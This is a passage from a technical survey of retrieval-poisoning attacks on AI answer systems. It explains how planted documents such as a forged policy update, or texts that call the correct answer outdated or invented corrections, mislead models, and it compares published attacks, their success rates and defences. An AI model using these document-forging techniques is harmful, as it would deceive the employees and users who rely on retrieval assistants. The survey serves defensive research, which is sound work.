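Rerankers can also make the opposite mistake and rank outdated text above current text. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with 51 timestamped Wikipedia passages, only one of which supported the current answer. Among the wrong passages that 19 rerankers placed above the right one, 84–98% were outdated. This share partly depends on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated, but the rerankers clearly didn't just pick the newest text.

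Both studies tested GPT-4o. In the *FRESCO* test, it placed the current passage in the top five 98.9% of the time when the question explicitly asked for the latest fact. However, its ranking score was only 49.5, where 100 means the right passage always came first and 50 means it always came second. In Fang and colleagues' test, its lists moved slightly towards newer dates. These results are compatible if a date is a weak signal that a better match in content can outweigh. Versions 3 and 4 of FIN-12 would match the invoice question about equally well, so even a weak signal might decide between them.

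The model that writes the answer can use dates differently from the ranking step. Oh and colleagues gave models two revisions of the same Wikipedia page and a question about a particular day. In one example, the older revision lists an ice hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets, the newer one lists him with the Boston Bruins, and the question asks for his team on 16 July 2025. Each revision came with its true revision time and an invented collection date. In one version of the prompt, the newer revision had the collection date 16 July and the older one had 17 July. The other version only swapped these two dates.

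Exchanging the two revisions' collection dates lowered the share of correct answers by 37.6–51.4 percentage points in five open-weight models tested on 595 pages. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. The models apparently relied on the revision whose collection date matched the day in the question. They were not choosing the newest date, because the older revision had the earlier date after the exchange that misled them. In that test, the other date was the day after the one in the question. When it was the day before, so that the matching date was the later of the two, the exchange still lowered the share of correct answers by 29.0–39.6 points. Exchanging dates that were months away from the question had little effect.

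Telling models not to select by collection date barely helped, and losses were still 37.9–50.8 points on a separate set of 128 pages. A planted document might therefore gain more from a date close to the one in the question than from the newest possible date. Employees seldom put a date in their questions, but many assistants include today's date in the prompt. Oh and colleagues didn't test whether that date has the same effect.

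Newer models did far better. On those 128 pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points after the exchange. Without the documents, they had answered at most 22% of the questions correctly, so memory can't explain most of this result. On invented records, GPT-6 Astra again lost almost nothing. Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points at its low effort setting, mainly because its answers were longer and no longer matched the expected wording exactly, though nearly all of them still included the right answer. Reasoning before answering may partly explain the newer models' results, since it reduced Qwen3.5's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. But Nemotron-3-Nano, which also reasons first, lost 51.8 points.

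These results don't show that the newest models can resist a forged date. Every prompt included the true revision times and explained what each date meant, so a model could ignore the collection dates and use the revision times. In the planted version 4, the false date is the one that is supposed to show which version is newest, and the prompt may contain nothing more reliable.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested whether calling an outdated document current makes models more likely to follow it. The models were given outdated guidance on questions they had answered correctly without it. An instruction to follow the document raised the share of answers that became wrong from 37% to 75% for a Qwen2.5 model and from 30% to 66% for a Llama 3.1 model. Adding that the document was the "most current" one had no detectable further effect, although with about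 50 questions per model the test could have missed a moderate one. In a separate stress test, a single outdated document, with no newer one alongside it, overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

Deployed AI answer engines cite newer pages than conventional search does. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared them with Google and found that, on automotive topics, the median age of cited pages was 148–217 days for the AI engines and 493 days for Google. The engines may have retrieved newer pages in the first place, so this doesn't establish that the models prefer them. The comparison also covers only pages whose dates the researchers could extract.

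### When newer text deserves preference

Preferring the newer of two documents is often right because many facts change. Suppose an older and a newer document disagree, and that in a share c of such cases the fact really changed. In the other cases one document contains an error, which is equally likely to be in either. The newer document is then right with probability

c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

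For payment limits, c might be 0.8, which makes the newer document right 90% of the time. For the boiling point of a pure substance at a fixed pressure, c is zero, so the newer document is right 50% of the time.

Suppose an attacker planted the newer document in a fraction *a* of disagreements. The probability that the newer document is correct becomes (1 − *a*)(1 + *c*)/2. With *a* at 5%, it falls to 85.5% for payment limits and 47.5% for boiling points. For facts that don't change, preferring newer text doesn't improve accuracy when the documents are honest, and it makes planted documents more effective.

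*FRESCO* measures this trade-off using TempRALM, a method that adds a recency score to the relevance score. TempRALM raised the ranking score on changing facts from 62.4 to 77.8, but lowered it from 60.9 to 40.3 on ordinary factual questions, where the passages had random timestamps. An and colleagues then used a language model to criticise the reranker's errors and rewrite its instructions over several rounds. The best instruction for changing facts scored 79.2 on them and 59.4 on the ordinary questions, so the trade-off is smaller than TempRALM's results suggest. However, the timestamps for changing facts were accurate in this test, and a reranker that gives more weight to dates may also be more vulnerable to false ones.

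Ideally, a model would decide for each question whether the fact can change. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) found that smaller models rarely detect the underlying conflict, and that larger models detect it but don't act on their own judgement of whether the fact can change.

Even for facts that change, the newest text may not be the one that applies. If someone in the finance department saved a draft version 5 yesterday with a limit of $5,000, it would be newer than every other version by its printed, modification and ingestion dates. It would have no effective date, because nobody has approved it. A reader would probably notice "draft" in the file's title, but a chunk from the middle of the file may contain the new limit without that label.

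Approved policies that haven't taken effect pose a different problem, because the model has to compare the effective date with the date of the question. Ahmed and colleagues tested a similar case, guidance that had expired. They kept each document the same and asked about it on two dates, one before the guidance expired and one after. Given only the dates, models changed their answers little. When the prompt stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less. Large models can evidently apply a stated period of validity, but they don't check who stated it, so someone who plants a false policy can give it an effective date that has already passed.

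Minor edits can make old text look new even without an attacker. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which most web page updates were minor, and note that fixing a typo can reset the displayed date. Correcting the phone number in version 3 also reset its modification date. The newer date favours version 3, which happens to be the right version in April but will be the wrong one after 1 July, when the file may still be in the index.

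Such errors limit how much sorting by date can help. When Ahmed and colleagues ranked one current and two outdated documents partly by recency, the share of answers that became wrong fell by 4.6–10.0 percentage points if the dates were accurate. The gains were small without dates, and incorrect dates could push outdated documents ahead of the current one.

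## Claims to replace an existing document

Document B supersedes document A on certain matters, from a given date, if someone with authority over A has decided that B governs those matters in A's place from then on. A later date on B doesn't establish this, because it describes only B and not B's relation to A. Once a policy takes effect, it governs every question in its scope until another document supersedes it on that question.

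A document can be newer than another without replacing it. A training slide from May that quotes a $5,000 limit is newer than FIN-12 version 3 and covers the same subject, but nobody decided that it should replace the policy. If a foreign subsidiary issues its own payment policy in June, that policy is genuine and even newer, but it governs only the subsidiary.

B doesn't have to be newer either. Suppose the CFO really does bring in version 4, finds that it causes mistaken payments, and reinstates version 3 in September. Version 3 now supersedes version 4, although its text is more than a year older. An assistant that sorts by printed date would keep quoting version 4.

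### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating a reason for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe something contrary, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to stop relying on the original evidence. If one thermometer shows 20°C and a second one beside it shows 25°C, the second reading rebuts the first. Learning that the first thermometer is broken undercuts its reading, but the temperature may still be 20°C.

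A planted document that only gives a $10,000 limit rebuts version 3. A notice that the company has withdrawn version 3 undercuts it without giving any limit. The planted version 4 does both. It also explains why version 3 disagrees with it, so if the model finds version 3 in the same prompt, the contradiction is consistent with version 4's claim to replace it.

Invented numbers show how much this can matter. If the limit is $1,000, version 3 is sure to give that figure. If the limit were $10,000 and had not changed recently, an official policy would give $1,000 only by mistake, perhaps 5% of the time. Version 3 then multiplies the odds in favour of $1,000 by 1/0.05 = 20. But if the alternative is that version 4 replaced version 3, an old copy with the $1,000 limit would still be available perhaps 80% of the time. Version 3 then multiplies the odds by only 1/0.8 = 1.25. A handbook and a support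 ticket with the old limit would add little, because they could also be left over from before the change.

This reasoning holds only when replacement is plausible. Researchers have mostly tested claims that a newer version replaces an older one on general-knowledge questions, many of which have fixed answers, and models often accepted the claims anyway. When asked in one test who won the first football World Cup, GPT-4o-mini answered Brazil after reading a planted text that dismissed the correct answer, Uruguay, as outdated.

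### How four attacks discredit the correct answer

Simpler single-document attacks, such as PoisonedRAG and AuthChain with its invented endorsement, state the false answer and don't mention the correct one. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) suggests that attackers left out the correct answer because they feared that mentioning it might lead the model to use what it had learned in training. Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 mention the correct answer and give reasons to dismiss it.

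*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earliest of these attacks, CorruptRAG. Its planted text repeats the question, labels the correct answer outdated and wrong, and claims that newer data supports the false answer. One variant uses fixed wording, and the other uses a language model to rewrite that wording as ordinary prose.

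*ToxicRAG* uses an invented history instead of a bare label. The planted document presents the correct answer as the established one, describes fictional events that overturned it, and then lists organizations that supposedly endorse the false answer (15 by default). *KEPo* (2026) attacks systems that store facts as a graph in a similar way, using an invented recent source to deny the old answer.

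DenialRAG's planted text presents the correct answer as a common mistake, gives a specific reason why earlier sources made it, and ends by appealing to records or an institution. Lawrence Technological University's *RAG Security* similarly describes an attack called VENOM as making a conflict between sources look like a correction.

*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called MONOLOGUE. The attacker plants text that acknowledges the correct answer was right according to the official record, but claims that the record was later corrected. Before planting anything, the attacker asks the target system six questions to find out which sources it treats as reliable and where it has little evidence.

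Both DenialRAG and MONOLOGUE used a question about the number of episodes in one season of a television series. The correct answer was 23 and the attacker's was 24. DenialRAG's text attributed 23 to a counting error in earlier summaries. MONOLOGUE's text presented 23 as the original count and attributed 24 to later studio records, and Llama-3.1-8B repeated this account in its answer.

| Attack | Status given to the correct answer | Explanation of the disagreement |
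| --- | --- | --- |
| CorruptRAG | Outdated and wrong | Other sources are old |
| ToxicRAG | Accepted until recently | Invented events overturned it |
| DenialRAG | A common mistake | Earlier sources made a specific error |
| MONOLOGUE | Right by the earlier record | Someone later corrected the record |

### Success rates and test conditions

All four studies planted one document per question, used 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and retrieved five passages in their main tests. The table gives success rates for the three question sets in that order, with a range where a study tested several models or variants.

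| Attack | Models | Genuine passages in the store | Success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CorruptRAG | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million | 85–97 / 84–98 / 85–96 |
| ToxicRAG | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | 115–127, 200 and 9,139 | 86–91 / 74–80 / 61–63 |
| DenialRAG | Eight, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 44–89 / 44–94 / 31–86 |
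| MONOLOGUE | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 4 12B, Phi-4 14B | 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million | 52–82 / 65–82 / 24–50 |

CorruptRAG succeeded more often than every attack that Zhang and colleagues compared it with. On the same models, PoisonedRAG with a single text succeeded on 52–83% of questions, and injecting an instruction to give the false answer succeeded on 64–95%. A variant of PoisonedRAG whose attacker knows the retriever's parameters did no better overall than the standard version, at 48–75%. A fourth attack, which optimised its text only for retrieval, almost never produced the attacker's answer.

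*ToxicRAG* compared its method with PoisonedRAG, both variants of CorruptRAG, and AuthChain. Its method scored 0–11 percentage points higher than the best of them, depending on the model and question set. These margins are weak evidence because the four models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, the study tested no defences, and each figure comes from a single run. The study may also have tested different attacks on different samples of questions.

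The stores were also tiny. For Natural Questions, the index held 100 planted documents and as few as 115 genuine passages, so planted text made up nearly half of it. The study also reports lower rates for Llama 3 8B in a separate comparison of retrievers than in the main test, though the settings appear to be the same. The rate was 71% instead of 88% on Natural Questions, 70% instead of 80% on HotpotQA, and 56% instead of 62% on MS MARCO. ToxicRAG's leads on that model were 5, 11 and 4 points, so the unexplained gap is larger than the lead on Natural Questions and MS MARCO.

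The planted document seems to have been persuasive when a model saw it. On MS MARCO, it reached the prompt for only 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61–63%. PoisonedRAG's texts reached the prompt for 88% of questions but succeeded on 34–43%.

Zhao and colleagues used a stricter test, searching the full collections and counting a success only if the response endorsed the false answer. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, MONOLOGUE succeeded 60.4% of the time on average, compared with 55.6% for the rewritten variant of CorruptRAG, 52.6% for AuthChain, 41.4% for an injected instruction and 26.8% for PoisonedRAG. But MONOLOGUE, CorruptRAG and AuthChain each came first in four of the 12 combinations. MONOLOGUE's six preliminary questions had no clear benefit. Skipping them lowered success from 82% to 73% on Natural Questions, which could be chance (p = 0.078), and made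 even less difference on the other sets.

Success rates from different papers aren't comparable, even for the same attack. Against GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues report 85%, 89% and 88% for the rewritten variant of CorruptRAG on the three question sets. Zhurekbay and colleagues report 44%, 57% and 36%, with the same retriever and number of passages. Zhurekbay and colleagues scored answers by string matching, while Zhang and colleagues used a language model as judge. But in a check on MS MARCO with GPT-4o-mini, the two methods differed by only three points for this attack. Zhurekbay and colleagues also kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, which may explain part of the gap. The prompts or model versions may have differed too.

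### Outnumbered by correct passages

If a claim to replace an existing document makes a model give rival documents less weight, adding correct passages should help less against that claim than against a plain false statement. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini. For each question, they added five passages with the correct answer to the store and doubled the number of retrieved passages to ten. The table shows the success rate before and after these changes.

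| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% | 69% → 17% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% | 92% → 72% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% | 96% → 77% |

The correct passages nearly eliminated the effect of the bare false statement but reduced that of the supersession claim by only 14–24 points, as the distinction between rebutting and undercutting would predict. The planted text has already described the correct answer as outdated, so each added passage that repeats it looks like another outdated source.

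This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the texts also differ in length and style. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each planted text was still among the ten passages. But their two attacks and PoisonedRAG all begin with a copy of the question and had similar retrieval rates before the change, so retrieval probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

DenialRAG also worked in long prompts. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions with one to 20 retrieved passages, always including the planted one. Its success rate stayed at 87–93% on Mistral-7B and 83–90% on Llama-3.1-8B. However, most of the added passages may not have contained the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 questions from that dataset and found that most had fewer than three supporting passages among the top five.

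### Which parts of the text matter

A planted text of this kind can contain a label for the old answer, a story about why it changed, endorsements and a copy of the user's question. Any of these might explain the attack's success, and the ablations only partly separate their effects.

Zhang and colleagues deleted single words from the label, such as "outdated" or "incorrect", and success fell by at most six points. They never removed the whole label, and the sentence still presented the correct answer as wrong without the deleted word, so these tests show little about the effect of the label as a whole.

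When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the whole denial from DenialRAG's text in tests on four models, average success across the three question sets fell from 75% to 58%. With a single sentence that rejected the correct answer but left out the longer explanation, success was 71%. The explanation, which is the part that undercuts earlier sources by saying why they were wrong, therefore added only about five points. Some of that gain may have come from the closing appeal to records, which the shorter text apparently also lacked. Placement mattered more, because moving the denial to the end of the passage cut success to 63%.

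Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effect of including a story about how the record changed. They tested six kinds of planted text on Llama-3.1-8B with the 100 Natural Questions targets. The text acknowledged the correct answer as the earlier record, denied it or left it out, and they tested each of these three versions with and without the story.

| Treatment of the correct answer | With a story | Without a story |
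| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledged | 82% | 65% |
| Denied | 73% | 64% |
| Left out | 60% | 55% |

The story added 17 points when the text acknowledged the correct answer, nine when the text denied it, and five when the text omitted it. This makes sense because a story about a change needs an earlier answer to change from. Removing the story from the acknowledging text lost 20 questions and gained three, which is very unlikely to be chance. With a story, acknowledging the correct answer beat omitting it by 22 points. Acknowledging also beat denying by nine points, but that difference is less certain (p = 0.078), and without a story acknowledging and denying were about equal.

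The planted text reached the prompt for at least 94% of questions in all six conditions, so these differences arose when the model wrote its answer. But some of the 82% comes from selection, because MONOLOGUE tests each draft on the attacker's own model and rewrites those that fail. Without this step, the rate was 72%. The comparison also used only one small model and one set of 100 questions.

The effect of endorsements remains unknown. *ToxicRAG* varied the number of endorsing bodies from 5 to 25 and found little change, but it never tested a document with no endorsing bodies or one without the invented events. Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't test removing only the closing appeal to an institution.

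None of the ablations removes the repeated question. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG put it at the front of the planted text, and MONOLOGUE uses it as the title. When Zhang and colleagues moved it to the end, the success of the fixed wording fell by 13–19 points, although the text reached the prompt at least as often. The rewritten variant lost between zero and ten points. The copied question therefore affects the model's answer as well as retrieval, possibly because a question followed by a statement looks like a finished answer. An FAQ page could plausibly open with the employee's question, but a policy normally wouldn't, so a forged FIN-12 might be somewhat less effective than these attacks.

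No study has tested undercutting by itself, with a document that only discredits the trusted source. Every planted text in these experiments also asserted the false answer.

### Denials and updates on newer models

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five attacks on older and newer models. How a text dismissed the correct answer made a large difference on the newest OpenAI model they tested.

| Attack on GPT-5.5 | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
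| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 46% | 46% | 30% |
| AuthChain | 38% | 47% | 29% |
| DenialRAG | 44% | 44% | 31% |
| Injected instruction | 54% | 57% | 53% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 76% | 91% | 69% |

Against GPT-5.5, a document that stated a false answer worked no better when it also denied the correct one. Calling the correct answer outdated raised the success rate by 30–45 points over stating the false answer alone. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a capable model can check a flat denial against what it learned in training, but can't easily rule out that something changed afterwards. If this is right, better knowledge from training protects a model less against claims that an answer is outdated than against plain false statements.

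Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't check whether newer models mention both answers more often. If they do, string matching may inflate the figures for CorruptRAG. The pattern also varies between models. On GPT-4o, DenialRAG slightly outperformed CorruptRAG on all three question sets. On GPT-5.2, the injected instruction succeeded on 91–99% of questions, more than any other attack.

CorruptRAG succeeded with a label that discredits the other sources. Ahmed and colleagues found no detectable effect from calling an outdated document the "most current" one, possibly because that label described only the document itself and the prompt contained no others. The models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

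GPT-5.5 did not learn about FIN-12 in training, so a flat denial of version 3 might persuade it as effectively as a claimed update does. However, none of these four studies tested private documents.

### Amendments, corrections and other people's policies

A real document often replaces only part of another. Suppose section 2 of FIN-12 version 3 sets the $1,000 limit, and section 5 requires two signatures on any payment to a new supplier. The CFO then issues a genuine one-page amendment that raises the limit to $10,000. The set S contains only the limit. An employee who asks about a $6,000 invoice from a new supplier still needs two signatures, because section 5 remains in force. If an assistant treated the amendment as a full replacement, it would discard section 5 and wrongly answer that one signature is enough. Ignoring the amendment would also cause errors, because the assistant would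 apply the old $1,000 limit to a $6,000 invoice from an established supplier.

Amendments are also convenient for an attacker. A forged version 4 has to reproduce the whole policy convincingly, but a forged amendment needs only one sentence about the limit and a reference to version 3. The rest of version 3 stays in force, so employees who rely on it will notice nothing unusual.

A correction and an amendment apply from different dates. If an amendment in March raises the limit to $10,000, version 3's lower limit still applies to February. If a notice instead states that version 3 contained a typing error and that the limit was always $10,000, the correction applies from the day version 3 took effect. An auditor checking whether a $6,000 payment in February needed two signatures would therefore answer yes after an amendment and no after a genuine correction.

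Only a correction makes sense for questions about fixed facts, and DenialRAG and MONOLOGUE both imitate one. In a company, a false correction is harder to expose than a false amendment. A finance officer who suspects an amendment can ask whether the CFO decided to raise the limit. A correction doesn't depend on such a decision, so a "no" wouldn't refute it. The officer would have to find out what the CFO originally approved, and the copy of version 3 in the knowledge base can't settle this because its accuracy is in dispute.

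Suppose the sales director writes a memo stating that it replaces FIN-12 for client entertainment and that one signature is enough up to $10,000. The authority and recency claims are true, because she wrote and approved the memo and it is newer than version 3. The supersession claim is false, because she has no power over the finance department's policy. A check that the memo came from her would pass, and there may be no attacker, since she may sincerely believe she has that power.

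A better test than ownership is who has the power to change the old document. The board doesn't own FIN-12 in any everyday sense, but it could presumably override the policy with a resolution that isn't a new version of it. Version 3 might also let regional offices set their own limits. The old document is often a good place to find out who has this power. If a clause in version 3 allows only the CFO to amend the policy, the assistant has grounds to reject the sales director's memo, and someone who can only add files can't alter that clause. The clause won't stop a forger who attributes the change to the CFO, because the assistant would still need to know whether she really approved it.

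A planted document could also withdraw version 3 without replacing it, for example with a notice that the policy is suspended pending review. This is undercutting alone, because the notice contains no limit that contradicts the one in version 3. An assistant that relies on the notice may tell the employee that no signature rule currently applies.

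## Why checking for contradictions is not enough

When versions 3 and 4 of FIN-12 are both in the prompt, their limits contradict each other, and a system could detect this before it answers. Researchers have built many methods for this, called conflict resolution, which compare retrieved passages with each other or with what the model learned in training. They designed most of these methods to handle ordinary errors, such as irrelevant search results and outdated web pages. A forged policy update is harder to handle because genuine updates also contradict older documents.

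### Three ways to weigh conflicting passages

In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Google Search and found that the model's memory conflicted with the search results on 19.2% of questions. Memory was right in 47.4% of these cases and the search results in the other 52.6%, so always trusting one of them would give the wrong answer in about half of these cases.

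AstuteRAG has three steps. The model first writes a passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable information. It then sorts this passage and the retrieved ones into groups that agree with each other and discards irrelevant material. Finally, it drafts an answer for each group, compares how reliable the answers seem, and picks one. AstuteRAG chose the right answer in about 80% of the conflicts.

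Each passage's source label only shows whether it came from the model's own memory or from external text, so both versions of FIN-12 would be labeled external. The model has no memory of an invented company's rule, so the first step should produce nothing, leaving two external documents that disagree.

*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, that models sometimes ignore retrieved text that contradicts what they learned in training. The model first writes down information from its training that is relevant to the question and breaks this into single facts. The software then splits the retrieved text into chunks and selects those most similar to the facts. The model drafts an answer from these chunks, judges whether the draft is reliable and complete, adds more of the retrieved text if it isn't, and reasons its way to a final answer.

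FaithfulRAG is meant to make a model's answers follow the retrieved text. One of its test sets, FaithEval, uses passages that lead to conclusions contradicting what models learned in training, and it treats the passages' answer as correct. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.6% on this test set without the passages, 63.3% with them, and 79.8% with FaithfulRAG. An attacker who plants a document wants the model to behave in much the same way.

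Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, introduced MADAM-RAG, which has several copies of a model debate the answer. Each copy, called an agent, reads one document and answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, combines the answers into one response with an explanation. The agents read this and may revise their answers. In round t, agent i produces

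r_i(t) = L_i(q, d_i, y(t−1), x(t−1))

where L_i is the agent, q is the question, d_i is the agent's document, and y and x are the aggregator's answer and explanation from the previous round. The debate ends after a fixed number of rounds, or sooner if it meets a stopping rule.

MADAM-RAG deliberately keeps several answers when a question is ambiguous. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, one document may describe the basketball player and another a professor of the same name, so two birth years are correct. The aggregator should report both and drop a third year that comes from a false document. This design could fail on a question about a payment limit, because the aggregator may treat the forged limit as a second valid answer.

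### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method designed to withstand a deliberate attacker. It splits the retrieved passages into small groups, or single passages, and the model answers from each group separately. In one variant, the software extracts keywords from these answers and keeps those that appear in enough of them. The model then writes the final answer from the keywords, without the passages. Another variant combines the next-token probabilities that the model computes from each group.

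A planted passage can influence only its own group's answer, whatever it contains. For some questions, this allowed Xiang and colleagues to prove a lower bound on the quality of the response,

M(r′, a) ≥ τ

for every response r′ that an attacker could cause by adding up to k′ passages. M scores a response against the correct answer a, and τ is the guaranteed score. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and the proof covered 38%. Against PoisonedRAG and injected instructions, it cut the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The models in these tests (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5) are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

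RobustRAG also blocks undercutting if each passage forms its own group. This grouping prevents a planted notice that version 3 has been withdrawn from changing how the model interprets version 3, but it also prevents a genuine notice from doing so, because the model processes each passage separately.

Suppose the system retrieves five documents. Version 3, the employee handbook, a training page and an old support ticket all give the limit as $1,000, while version 4 gives it as $10,000. A majority vote favours $1,000 by four to one, which is right if version 4 is planted but wrong if the CFO really issued it. In that case, the vote stays wrong until the company corrects or removes enough of the old copies. Correcting two would give the new limit a majority of three to two.

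Xiang and colleagues say that a robust answer is possible only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. Just after a real change, the new version may be the only passage with the right answer, and leftover copies of the old version may outnumber it just as planted passages could. Xiang and colleagues also exclude timestamps as evidence because an attacker can manipulate them, so nothing in RobustRAG favors the newer text.

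### A false update that fits the known facts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argued in *PURPOSE* that earlier attacks were an easy test for conflict resolution because they contradicted the correct answer directly. Their attack, PURPOSE, presents the false answer as the result of a recent event. For a question about who runs a company, the planted text describes an invented handover to someone else, without denying that the known chief executive held the post.

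The attacker first asks a public model what it knows about the question and uses these facts, F, as a substitute for whatever the target system will treat as settled. The attacker then invents an event e that should meet three conditions, where ỹ is the false answer, y* is the correct one, ⊨ means "implies" and ⊥ is a contradiction.

| Condition | In words | In the planted version 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
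| F ∪ {e} ⊭ ⊥ | The event doesn't contradict the known facts | Version 3 really did set a $1,000 limit in 2025 |
| F ∪ {e} ⊨ ỹ | The facts and the event together imply the false answer | A $6,000 invoice now needs only one signature |
| e ⊨ ¬y* | The event alone rules out the correct answer | The CFO has raised the limit to $10,000 |

All three conditions can hold only if the known facts refer to particular times. An undated statement that the limit is $1,000 would contradict the event, but a statement that the limit was $1,000 in 2025 is compatible with a different limit in 2026. Policies fit this pattern well because version 3 states a limit that applies only from its effective date.

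A fixed fact has no newer version, so the attack has to invent a change to the record. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the question is who has won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. The correct answer is Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who has six, while Michael Jordan has five. The planted text described an invented review that reassigned one of Abdul-Jabbar's awards to Jordan. Wang and colleagues consider this text consistent with both totals, but the review would leave Abdul-Jabbar with five. The text is consistent only with the weaker statement that the record used to credit him with six.

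In this example, all three conflict-resolution methods had the right information and still failed. AstuteRAG's memory step stated with high confidence that Abdul-Jabbar had won six awards, but the final answer was Jordan. FaithfulRAG listed both totals correctly, found no conflict with the planted text, and also answered Jordan. In MADAM-RAG, the aggregator at first dismissed the review as unsupported. But the agent with the planted document never changed its answer, and the aggregator ended up naming both players.

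### Results across models

Like most of the attacks described earlier, PURPOSE plants one document per question. The attacker knows the question and the correct answer but can't see the target system's retriever, model or retrieved passages. Wang and colleagues used 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO and retrieved five passages per question. They tested five models with AstuteRAG, FaithfulRAG and MADAM-RAG across the three datasets, for a total of 45 settings, and also tested the models with a plain pipeline. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the planted documents and judged the answers. Its judgements matched human labels on 293 of 300 answers. An attack also counted as successful if the model's answer treated both the false answer and the correct one as plausible.

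PURPOSE had the highest success rate in 35 of the 45 settings. Its competitors were PoisonedRAG; AuthChain, which uses invented endorsements; and PARADOX, which analyzes what the target system retrieves and presents the correct answer as outdated. PURPOSE's average lead over the strongest competitor was 14.7 percentage points under AstuteRAG, 6.5 under FaithfulRAG and 7.9 under MADAM-RAG, averaging 9.7 across the three, compared with 4.9 under the plain pipeline.

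The table shows PURPOSE's success rate on Natural Questions, with accuracy in the absence of an attack in brackets.

| Model | Plain pipeline | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% (73%) | 61% (89%) | 80% (60%) | 64% (62%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% (77%) | 11% (89%) | 76% (66%) | 21% (36%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 76% (67%) | 32% (89%) | 78% (70%) | 28% (48%) |
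| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% (74%) | 71% (90%) | 81% (76%) | 57% (74%) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60% (60%) | 19% (89%) | 79% (75%) | 26% (59%) |

FaithfulRAG gave no protection overall. Across all models and question sets, PURPOSE succeeded about 79% of the time under FaithfulRAG and 76% with the plain pipeline. This is unsurprising, because FaithfulRAG aims to make models follow retrieved text.

Under AstuteRAG, the success rate ranged from 11% with GPT-5.2 to 71% with Llama-3.3-70B. PURPOSE's lead over PARADOX, 14.7 points on average, also varied by model. Averaged over the three question sets, PURPOSE led by more than 30 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B but trailed by six points with GPT-5.2.

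AstuteRAG would probably protect a company's policies less than these figures suggest. Without an attack, it reached 89–90% accuracy on Natural Questions with every model, compared with 60–77% for the plain pipeline. Both used the same retriever and document store, so the additional right answers presumably came mostly from what the models had learned in training, which does not include FIN-12.

The low attack success rates against MADAM-RAG are less reassuring because the system often failed to answer even without an attack, which made it hard to mislead. With GPT-5.2, its accuracy on clean data was only 34–41% across the three question sets. After the attack on HotpotQA, about three quarters of its answers supported neither the correct answer nor the false one. With Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models in Wang, Prasad and colleagues' original tests, MADAM-RAG was 72–90% accurate on clean data,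 but PURPOSE succeeded 35–57% of the time.

The comparison across 45 settings also leaves out CorruptRAG, the attack that labels the correct answer outdated. Wang and colleagues tested a reproduction of its rewritten variant separately on four of the models. Under AstuteRAG, it averaged 26% and PURPOSE averaged 42%. With GPT-5.2, though, CorruptRAG's simple claim that the old answer is outdated worked better than PURPOSE's story designed to fit the known facts. CorruptRAG scored 18%, 49% and 15% on the three question sets, compared with 11%, 23% and 8% for PURPOSE.

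Another problem is that each attack chose its own false answers, so PURPOSE's may have been easier for a model to accept. In one case from the study, the correct location of mitochondria in sperm was the midpiece and the false answer was "head and midpiece", which a model has less reason to reject because it is half right.

PURPOSE worked both on facts that can change and on facts that can't. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions by type and averaged the results over the five models. Under AstuteRAG, the attack succeeded on 34–53% of questions whose answers change over time and 21–40% of those with fixed answers, depending on the question set.

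### Fluency and agreement with known facts

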